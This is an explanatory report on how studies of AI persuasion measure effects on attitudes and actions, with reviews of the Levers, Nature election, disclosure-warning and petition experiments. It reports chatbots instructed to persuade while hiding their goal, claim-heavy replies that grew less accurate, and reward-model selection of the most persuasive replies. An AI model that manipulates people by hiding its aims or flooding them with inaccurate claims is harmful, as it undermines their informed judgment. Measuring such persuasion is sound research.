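# Measuring belief and behavior change in human-subject studies of AI persuasion

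## How a persuasion experiment produces a number

Researchers who study AI persuasion measure how much a conversation with an AI system changes what people think and do. The systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to converse in writing on almost any subject. Researchers instruct a model to argue for something, such as a policy or a charity, let volunteers chat with it for a few minutes, and then compare those volunteers with similar people who did not.

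Persuasion experiments are much older than AI. In the 1920s the political scientist Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and gave 2,700 others nothing. 42% of the first group registered, compared with 33% of the second. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of how messages affect consumers, voters, donors and investors, counts this among the earliest studies of get-out-the-vote efforts. Experiments with AI can be far larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults.

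Some AI safety rules set limits by how far a model can change people's beliefs and behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments measuring such changes, which Google DeepMind has reported under its own safety framework. A single experiment yields several numbers, so whether a model crosses a limit can depend on which measure the researchers chose.

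### One study from start to finish

Imagine a team that wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. The team recruits 1,000 adults through Prolific, an online marketplace where people take part in research for money. Applicants first write a few sentences, which screens out those unlikely to manage a written conversation. The rest give their consent, supply their age and other background facts, and rate their agreement with three statements about the tax, each from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers is the first rating. (Any single answer contains some noise, such as a slip of the slider or an odd reading of a word, and averaging cancels part of it.)

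A computer then randomly assigns half the participants to talk with a model that argues for the tax and the other half to talk with a model about gardening. In the *Levers* experiments, which followed much the same order, conversations ran for two to ten turns. After the conversation, everyone rates the same three statements again, and the team explains what the study was about.

Say both groups averaged 45 at the start. The group that heard the case for the tax now averages 59, and the gardening group 47. The treatment effect is the gap between the two final averages, 12 points. The first group rose by 14 points, but the gardening group also rose by 2 without hearing about the tax, perhaps because people answer a question differently the second time they see it. The first group would presumably have risen by those 2 points anyway, so they are not counted as an effect of the AI.

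The team can say that the AI *caused* the 12-point gap because participants were assigned to their conversations at random. Every participant has two possible final ratings, one after the persuasive chat and one after the gardening chat, but nobody can observe both. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything that came before the conversation, including traits that no one thought to measure. The control group's average can therefore be used to estimate how the treatment group would have answered after the gardening chat. If people had picked their own conversation, those already warming to the tax might have picked the one about the tax, and the gap would have reflected both their existing leanings and the model's effect.

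The causal reading still rests on three assumptions, listed by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*: the randomization worked, one participant's assignment does not affect another's answers, and people do not drop out at different rates or for different reasons in the two groups. The third is the most likely to fail in a chat study, since an irritating chatbot can drive away the people it failed to persuade. Suppose 25 of the 500 people in the treatment group quit in annoyance, and that they would have rated the tax at 10. Without them, the group's average rises from 59 to 61.6, and the apparent effect grows from 12 points to 14.6. In the *Levers* experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some sign that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and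 colleagues replaced each missing final rating with the person's first rating, in effect assuming no change, and their main results held.

The first rating makes the estimate more precise, though random assignment alone would make it unbiased. Precision is a problem because people's opinions of a tax differ far more than a ten-minute chat changes them. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 30 points. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(2/500), or about 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval around the 12-point effect runs from 8.3 to 15.7. Adjusting for the first rating removes much of this variation because it accounts for where each person started. If first and final ratings correlate at *r*, a fraction 1 − *r*² of the variance remains. At *r* = 0.8 that is 36%, so the standard error falls to 1.1 points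 and the interval narrows to between 9.8 and 14.2. Without the first rating, the same precision would take nearly three times as many people.

Many political scientists long avoided asking the same question twice. Participants who have just given a rating may stay near it to look consistent, or may guess the study's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) reported six studies that found roughly the same effects with and without a first rating. Jordan and colleagues later tested 13,163 American adults and found smaller effects with a first rating in 16 of 18 comparisons, though the difference was often too small to rule out chance. AI experiments that take a first rating may therefore report effects that are a little too small. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the design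 for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. A study that aims to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs around 1,000 people without a first rating and between 200 and 600 with one. A later version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reports the same finding and makes the same recommendation.

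### What the AI is compared with

The gardening chat is only one possible control. If the imaginary team had run several comparison groups at once, it might have found results like these (all figures invented).

| Comparison group | Its final average | AI group (59) minus this group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message (blank page or unrelated video) | 46 | 13 | Everything about the conversation, including the mere fact of having one |
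| Neutral chat | 47 | 12 | The persuasive content of the conversation |
| Static text by the same model | 54 | 5 | Conversation over reading |
| One-sided information cards | 55 | 4 | An AI advocate over slanted reading matter |
| Human persuader | 56 | 3 | The AI over those particular humans |

The AI performed identically in every row, and the effect ranges from 3 points to 13.

A no-message control is the cheapest to run. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed their control group a video on an unrelated subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used either an unrelated video or a blank page, and kept everyone on the page for at least 30 seconds. With this kind of control, a difference between the groups might come from the chat itself, which could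 improve people's mood or tire them whatever its subject. A neutral-chat control removes that possibility because both groups talk with an AI but only one is given an argument. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, as did Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

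When the comparison group reads static text, the experiment tests whether conversation adds anything rather than whether the AI persuades at all. In the *Levers* experiments, some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of having a conversation, and the researchers subtracted one group's final average directly from the other's. A conversation also delivers more words, so some of its advantage may come from length. In the contest with expert humans, the AI averaged 294 words in a single reply.

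Information cards are the most demanding of the text comparisons. The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments flipped over cards that deliberately favored one side, as the model did in the other groups. Slanted cards change people's minds too, so a result of "no difference" doesn't mean that the AI had no influence. The AI could have had a large effect on opinion if the cards had an equally large one.

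The meaning of a comparison with human persuaders depends on who the humans are and what they do. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the AI was compared with a teacher in a three-minute video, and in the next with a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Neither could reply to the viewer. The humans in the 2026 contest typed live, and ranged from randomly chosen Prolific workers paid £12 an hour to elite competitive debaters with about eight hours of paid preparation. "More persuasive than humans" therefore has no fixed meaning across these cases. A gap of 3 points could also mean that the AI scored 12 and the human 9, or that the AI scored 3 and the human 0, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues ran a neutral chat alongside their human persuaders.

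### Points, percentage points, standard deviations and odds

A point is one unit on a 0–100 scale. An effect of 12 points is an average, so different patterns of change can produce it. Everyone may have moved by 12 points, or one person in five may have moved by 60 while the rest did not change.

Results from shorter scales must first be converted to a 100-point scale. A scale with five answer options has four steps between its ends, so each step equals 25 points. On a seven-option scale, each step equals about 17. The conversion treats all steps as equal by convention; nobody knows whether the distance from "disagree" to "neutral" matches the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree".

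An effect in percentage points is a change in the share of people who meet some criterion. To calculate it from scale ratings, researchers choose a cutoff, often the midpoint, and count the people on each side. If ratings in the sugar-tax study follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 (only roughly possible on a scale with fixed ends), 46% of the control group and 62% of the treatment group lie above 50, so the 12-point effect becomes one of 16 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report both kinds of number. In their first experiment, the chatbots moved a three-question index by 0.363 of a step on a five-option scale, which is about 9 points, and raised the share of people supporting one of the three statements by about 13 percentage points. The *Levers* paper, by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the later paper on expert humans both label scale points "pp", although those figures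 are differences between average ratings, not shares of people.

Counting belief flips also requires a cutoff. Akbulut and colleagues count a flip when a participant starts on the opposite side of 50 from the persuader's goal and ends on the same side. If the goal is above 50, a move from 48 to 52 counts but a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not. People who start on the persuader's side, or at exactly 50, cannot flip, and the researchers instead track whether their view grew stronger.

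Researchers use standard deviation units to compare outcomes measured on different scales. They divide the effect by the standard deviation, so a 12-point effect on a scale with a standard deviation of 30 is 0.4 standard deviation units. Among people who agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 20, the same effect is 0.6. The result also depends on which standard deviation they use. If first and final ratings each have a standard deviation of 30 and correlate at 0.8, the change between them has a standard deviation of only 19, and dividing 12 points by that gives 0.63. A standardized effect is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which standard deviation they used.

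Odds ratios are common where the outcome is a yes or a no. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 10% chance means odds of 0.11. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, and a value of 1 means no difference. What a given ratio amounts to in people depends on the starting share *p*, since the new share is

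$$\frac{OR \times p}{1 - p + OR \times p}$$

An odds ratio of 2 raises a 10% baseline to 18%, a 50% baseline to 67% and a 90% baseline to 95%. The gains are 8, 17 and 5 percentage points, and the event does not become twice as likely in any of the three cases. Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios against the card-reading group, so interpreting them requires considering both the baseline and the control.

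Abstracts often also report the percentage by which one method is "more persuasive" than another, which comes from the ratio of their effects. In the invented table, static text moved people 7 points more than the neutral chat did, and conversation moved them 12 points more. Conversation was therefore 71% more persuasive than static text, a difference of 5 points on the scale.

### The persuasion rate

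None of these measures takes account of how many people were left to persuade. A gain of 5 percentage points is a modest result where 10% already agreed and a remarkable one where 90% did. Economists correct for this with the persuasion rate, the share of people not already convinced whom a message converts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula (as a fraction here, where they multiply by 100):

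$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here *y* is the share of a group that takes the action being studied, *e* is the share that received the message, and *T* and *C* stand for treatment and control. The last term, *y*₀, is the share that would have acted with no message. When *y*₀ is unknown, researchers usually substitute the share of the control group that acted.

Gosnell's cards raised registration by 9 percentage points, and 67% of the control group had not registered, so the persuasion rate is 9 ÷ 67, or 13.4%. When a message reaches only some of its targets, the calculation must also account for exposure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the hypothetical example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In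 a paid chat study, everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group has the conversation, so the exposure term is 1 and drops out. The persuasion rate in the sugar-tax study is 16 ÷ 54, or 30%.

Researchers could correctly report the effect in this imaginary experiment as 12 points, 0.4 standard deviations, 16 percentage points, an odds ratio of about 1.9 or a persuasion rate of 30%.

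The persuasion rate is the most fragile of these measures. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines it as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that they would not act without it. The formula recovers that probability only if the message doesn't stop anyone from acting who otherwise would. Suppose that out of every 100 people, the chatbot persuades 22 of the 54 who were unconvinced but loses the support of 6 of the 46 who already agreed. Support rises from 46 to 62, and the formula gives 30% as before, but the true rate is 22 ÷ 54, or 41%.

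It can also be far too high when the message reaches the control group. Suppose 20% of people would act unprompted, the message converts 80% of the others, and everyone in the treatment group hears it, as does half of the control group. Then 84% of the treatment group and 52% of the control group act. Using 52% in place of the true 20% makes the pool of persuadable people look too small, and the estimate comes out at 133% instead of 80%. Jun and Lee note that the usual approximation can exceed 100% in this way, and the published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* concludes that the common measure often overstates the causal rate. Leakage is a much bigger problem in studies of television or newspapers than in studies of a chat inside a survey.

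*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) adds a second rate, the share of people who agree because of the message among all recipients who now agree. In the sugar-tax study, again assuming that the chat repelled no one, this rate is 16 ÷ 62, or 26%. The first rate suits a campaigner deciding whether to send a message, while an investigator asking how much of the support for a measure an AI caused would want the second.

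### Belief, attitude, intention and behavior

This arithmetic works on any outcome, and researchers record several kinds. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that a sugar tax reduces diabetes. An attitude is a judgment for or against something, such as support for the tax. An intention is a plan to act, which a person might report by telling a researcher they would sign a petition. A behavior is the act itself. These don't always match. Someone may accept every claim about diabetes and still oppose the tax because they think it is none of the government's business, and many people who favor a cause never sign anything.

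Definitions of persuasion differ in which outcomes they cover. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) includes attempts to influence beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behaviors. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define a persuasive message as one whose sender has an interest in changing the receiver's behavior. They leave out research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes, as most studies of AI persuasion do.

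The papers also label outcomes inconsistently. In their public-policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues use "belief change" to mean movement in a participant's stance on a policy, which is an attitude outcome in this report's terms. Their finance experiments come closer to measuring belief in the strict sense, because participants divide a sum between two funds in the way they think will earn the most over five years.

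Whether a study measures intention or behavior depends on its procedure. Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions in their petition experiments and first asked participants whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Akbulut and colleagues instead asked participants whether they were interested in anonymously signing a petition on behalf of organizations invented for the study. They call this an in-principle commitment, and it is closer to intention. Their second test, whether participants would give up part of a promised bonus, measures behavior from the participant's side, because participants believed they were giving up the money.

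Ratings of how persuasive a message *seems* fit none of the four categories, because people can rate a message highly without changing their own position. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings, and cite earlier research in which perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely went together.

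## Survey experiments that measure stated attitudes

Most experiments on AI persuasion end with people rating an opinion. Much of the evidence comes from two papers published in December 2025. *Levers*, by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, reports experiments with British adults on policy issues. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, covers voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The British conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and the conversations about the 2024 US presidential election moved it by 2 or 3. The difference in topics probably explains much of that gap, but the two teams also measured opinion differently.

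### What moved British opinion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 unique individuals. The team randomly assigned each participant one political stance. In part of the first study, they used ten stances from polls by YouGov, a survey company. Otherwise they used 697 stances, which they assembled from YouGov's topics and a list written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

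The team varied the model, its instructions and its training, and compared the resulting effects.

| What the researchers changed | Change in the effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | +0.63 |
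| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, within chance |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | +2.29 |

Larger models were more persuasive when their training was otherwise the same. Among open models that the team trained identically for chat, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Among commercial models the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size predicted little. Those models also differ in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points that the team's trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

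In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study made them almost no more persuasive. Reward modeling worked better. In this method, a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, predicts how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies and sends the one with the highest prediction. The team reported that this raised the effect of a small Llama model, an open model made by Meta, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small models like this can run on a laptop, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the combination needs more computing power than a laptop has.

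In every conversation, the model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Some techniques that human persuaders use in campaigns did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing). Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.

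To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all of these methods, the team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Each prediction was based on other conversations, so a conversation could not be selected just because its own result happened to be high. The effect in that group was 15.9 points.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

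The models that persuaded best made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract all the checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, 466,769 in total. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions to compare. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

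These figures do not quite establish that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make replies longer or more confident. Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test in their Canadian and Polish experiments, where they instructed some chatbots not to use facts. Those chatbots were significantly less persuasive.

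One reviewer of the *Nature* paper doubted that the instruction isolated the role of facts, because it also ruled out rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking. The reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing". In reply, the researchers provided sample output in which a chatbot compares the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener, so the chatbots were evidently still making arguments of a sort. The result shows that vague advocacy works less well than specific advocacy, but the difference can't be attributed to facts alone because the chatbots were also barred from reasoning.

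Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 came from the older GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for other models. Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, the chatbots averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

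False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference within chance. This test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but other comparisons agree with its result. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Kamala Harris and no more persuasive. Plausibly, a model pushed to make a great many claims runs short of true ones.

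### Voters and candidates

For the US experiment, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Half discussed the policy they cared about most, and half discussed the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. Before and after the conversation, all participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) and said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

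Preferences moved 2 to 3 points toward the chatbot's candidate, and moved further when the conversation was about policy. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4.

The team found that shifts in preference around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland were two to three times as large as in the United States. Among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate, the share intending to vote for that candidate rose by about 10 percentage points. In Massachusetts, 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and their opinions moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on their initial views.

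The likeliest reason for the difference is how much people already knew. Suppose someone's opinion is the average of *n* pieces of information, and a conversation adds *k* more. The opinion then moves a fraction

$$\frac{k}{n + k}$$

of the distance between the old opinion and the one that the new information supports. Take a distance of 50 points and a conversation with six claims. A person who has heard 20 things about psychedelics policy moves by 11.5 points. A person who has heard 300 things about Trump moves by 1. The numbers are invented, but other evidence fits the idea. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on human campaigning in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well. In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics.

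The experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison between countries is not a clean test of this explanation. The American race had two main candidates, while Canada and Poland have multi-party systems. All the Canadian and Polish participants discussed policy, the more persuasive subject. The American chatbots also had instructions to both win over participants who favored the other side and make them less likely to vote. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these conflicting instructions may have weakened the effect.

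Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, give a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and conclude that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". That description fits the Canadian and Polish results. In the US presidential race, the effect of 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points is perhaps double that of advertising, and it took a conversation of several minutes with someone paid to take part. Lin and colleagues were more cautious, telling a reviewer that their effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US election.

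### How the measurement moves the result

A participant's starting point limits how far their rating can move. Someone who rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by 5 points at most. In the *Levers* experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the stance the AI argued for. In the most persuasive conditions, these averages were 15.9 and 26.1. If half the sample disagreed at the start, the other half must have moved by an average of 3.6 points to give the overall average of 9.4. If 80% had disagreed instead, the same conversations would have produced an overall average of 12.9.

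The choice of issue affects how much attitudes can shift, partly because the response scale has endpoints. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten stances to have moderate public support, which leaves most people room to move. In the US election experiment, most people who already favored the chatbot's candidate were at or near the end of the scale before the conversation began. Lin and colleagues therefore reported results separately for supporters and opponents. They also let participants choose the topic, expecting the largest effects on subjects people cared about. They later acknowledged that this might instead reduce the effects, because people may already know most of what a chatbot could tell them about their favorite issue.

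The comparison group also differed. The British studies subtracted the average of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The US election experiment had no such group, and randomly assigned people to a chatbot advocating for Harris or one advocating for Trump. Comparing the two adds their effects together. The share of people who intended to vote for Harris was 3.06 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking with the pro-Trump one. The figure of 2.1 given above is the change from before to after a conversation with one of the chatbots. Without a control group, it would also include any drift unrelated to the chatbot.

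*Nature* published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies with the paper, and several objections concern the preference scale. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed the paper before writing their commentary on it, pointed out that a scale running from one candidate to the other makes voters rate the candidates against each other. A rating of 50 could mean that a voter likes both candidates, dislikes both or has no interest in either. Another reviewer observed that a Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little.

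Lin and colleagues answered both objections with the question about voting, which also let people choose a third candidate or stay at home. This answers the second objection well, since some people did change their declared vote, but it is a weaker defense of the scale. The researchers argued that the two measures changed by similar amounts, but 2 points on a scale and 2 percentage points of voters are different quantities. The two changes could easily have differed in size if more people had started near the middle.

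One reviewer counted more than 40 analyses and asked for a correction for multiple tests, because with that many, some results will look significant by chance. After the researchers added one, a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure was no longer significant, but the main findings still were. The reviewer also believed that the correction would shrink the effects to the size of those from earlier human campaigns. The researchers rightly replied that such corrections affect how confident one should be in a result but do not change the estimated size of the effect.

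Conversations with a model also changed opinions more than text it wrote. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved British participants' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points more than the text did. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the text moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 points more. (The *Levers* paper gives the GPT-4o difference as 41%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.) With both models, the text moved opinions about two-thirds as far as the conversation did and took participants far less time.

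### What participants are told

Lin and colleagues told participants that the purpose of the dialogue was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", although they had given it a candidate to promote. Two papers from 2026 suggest that such introductions strongly influence the result.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 British adults and followed the *Levers* procedure closely. They used a newer OpenAI model, gave it the instruction that had worked best in *Levers*, and picked 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. All participants read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and all talked with the same chatbot. The groups differed only in the notice they saw on the survey page. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a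 card and a persistent banner labeling the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the stance it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

| Notice | Change in support for the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

These are before-and-after changes, so they may include some drift, but the differences between the randomly assigned groups do not.

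The label had no detectable effect on persuasion. Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, the researchers also ran an equivalence test to see how large an effect the data could rule out. Their 90% interval for the difference between label and no label runs from about −2 to +2 points, so the label might have cut persuasion by a sixth but is unlikely to have cut it by more. Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But it gave them no new information, since 98% or 99% of every group, including the one with no notice, said they had been talking with an AI chatbot.

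Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the label alone. People who saw the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more, but they did not leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice. The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the instruction to conceal its goal may have put them off more than the goal itself.

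Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a milder notice on 3,208 Americans, warning them that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on an average of five questions, one of which asked which of two charities should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, and the warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points. The reduction was about the same, 3.5 points, for participants who were also told which side the chatbot would take, although each of these estimates has an interval nearly 7 points wide.

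Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. However, the combined reduction was 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people who saw no warning. The two summaries differ because shifts varied widely between topics, and averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points.

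The 8.4-point shift may include regression to the mean as well as persuasion. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial position, except when the first rating was between 40 and 60. People whose first rating happened to be unusually high tend to give a lower one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them, and here that drop would look like persuasion. A warning cannot reduce that part of the shift, so it may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%.

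Studies that only labeled the source found a much smaller drop in persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Gallegos and colleagues, in which an AI label on written messages did not make them less persuasive. They also cite Boissin and colleagues, who found that dialogues changed participants' minds by about the same amount whether participants believed they were talking with an AI or a human. Together with the British result, these findings suggest that people discount a message when they learn that its source wants something from them, and that they don't infer this from an AI label. A laboratory that warns its participants could therefore report half the effect of one that does not, even with the same model and issues.

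### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants answer as they think the researchers want. In these studies, a person might rate a policy, spend nine minutes with a chatbot that praises it, and then rate the policy again. Many will guess that the study is about changing their mind, and moving the slider a little is an easy way to be helpful. Subtracting the control group's change does not remove this effect, because people who chatted about something else have no reason to move the slider in any particular direction.

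Demand effects do not easily explain the differences between persuasive chatbots. A chatbot told to use evidence shifted attitudes 2.3 points more than one with basic instructions, although participants neither chose nor saw those instructions. If politeness raises both groups' averages equally, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Demand effects are therefore less likely to distort the rankings of models and methods in the *Levers* experiments than the overall figure of 9.4 points. They could still affect the rankings, because a chatbot that makes 25 claims may also make its purpose more obvious.

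The small effects in the US election don't rule out demand effects. A participant eager to please could have moved the slider for Harris or Trump as easily as for a housing policy, but people may be polite only on questions they care little about. Both politeness and a lack of prior knowledge would produce larger shifts on unfamiliar policies, so the difference in effect sizes can't show how much each contributed.

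The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is more informative. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions knew exactly which way it was meant to move them. If they had been trying to oblige the researchers, this knowledge should have increased the shift, but the shift halved. However, a notice exposing a hidden agenda may also suggest to participants that the researchers hope to see resistance, so some of the reduction could be a demand effect in the other direction. The same doubt applies to the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested.

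Two further observations count against demand effects as the main explanation. Part of the *Levers* effect remained a month later, when participants were no longer talking to a chatbot they might want to please. Any wish to stay consistent with the first rating would also counteract the wish to please, and may explain the smaller effects that Jordan and colleagues found.

All of this evidence is indirect. In a direct test, researchers would give everyone the same conversation, tell a random half that the researchers expect support to rise, and tell the other half that the researchers expect it to fall. The gap between the two groups' final ratings would show how much people change their answers to match what the researchers expect. Researchers could also record an action that requires participants to spend time or money or give up some privacy, so that participants have to sacrifice something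 to be agreeable.

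## Experiments that record actions

Two large projects from spring 2026 recorded what people did after talking with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave British adults the chance to sign petitions run by real charities. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether people in three countries would make commitments such as giving up part of their pay.

Both teams found that AI can change what people do. In the British experiments, the AI affected signing more than opinion, while in DeepMind's experiments it affected commitments less than opinion. Much of that difference probably comes from the instructions each team gave the AI.

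### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments, with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. A computer assigned each person one of eight petitions. The petitions included the Electoral Reform Society's call for seats in parliament to match votes, the Woodland Trust's petition to protect trees, and one from Save the Children on child poverty. Six petitions appeared in both experiments.

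Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on seven-option scales, chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, and gave both ratings again. About a fifth of them discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The rest talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The petition then opened inside the survey, and only completed signatures counted. The researchers kept no copy of the email addresses, so a signature with an invented address would presumably have counted too.

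The team also recorded several actions that involved money or effort.

| Action | Cost to the participant | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition, first experiment | Name, email address, future emails | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition, second experiment | The same | +19.7 percentage points |
| Leaving a donation with the petition's charity instead of switching it to another | None | +11.3 percentage points |
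| Directing a separate £0.25 to the petition's charity | None | +6.1 percentage points |
| Giving away part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | Money | +£0.08, or 4.9% of the bonus |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise £0.03 a click | Effort | +2.3 clicks, worth about £0.07 |

The clicking result is the weakest, because it was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. The signing effects were fairly consistent across petitions. An effect of 19.7 percentage points means about one extra signature for every five conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that their own effects were comparable or larger, although the earlier studies varied widely.

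Opinions changed much less than signing did. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18. The effect on signing can be put on roughly the same scale by dividing it by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. That standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who say yes, and it never exceeds 0.5. The effect on signing was therefore at least 0.197 ÷ 0.5, or 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice either effect on support.

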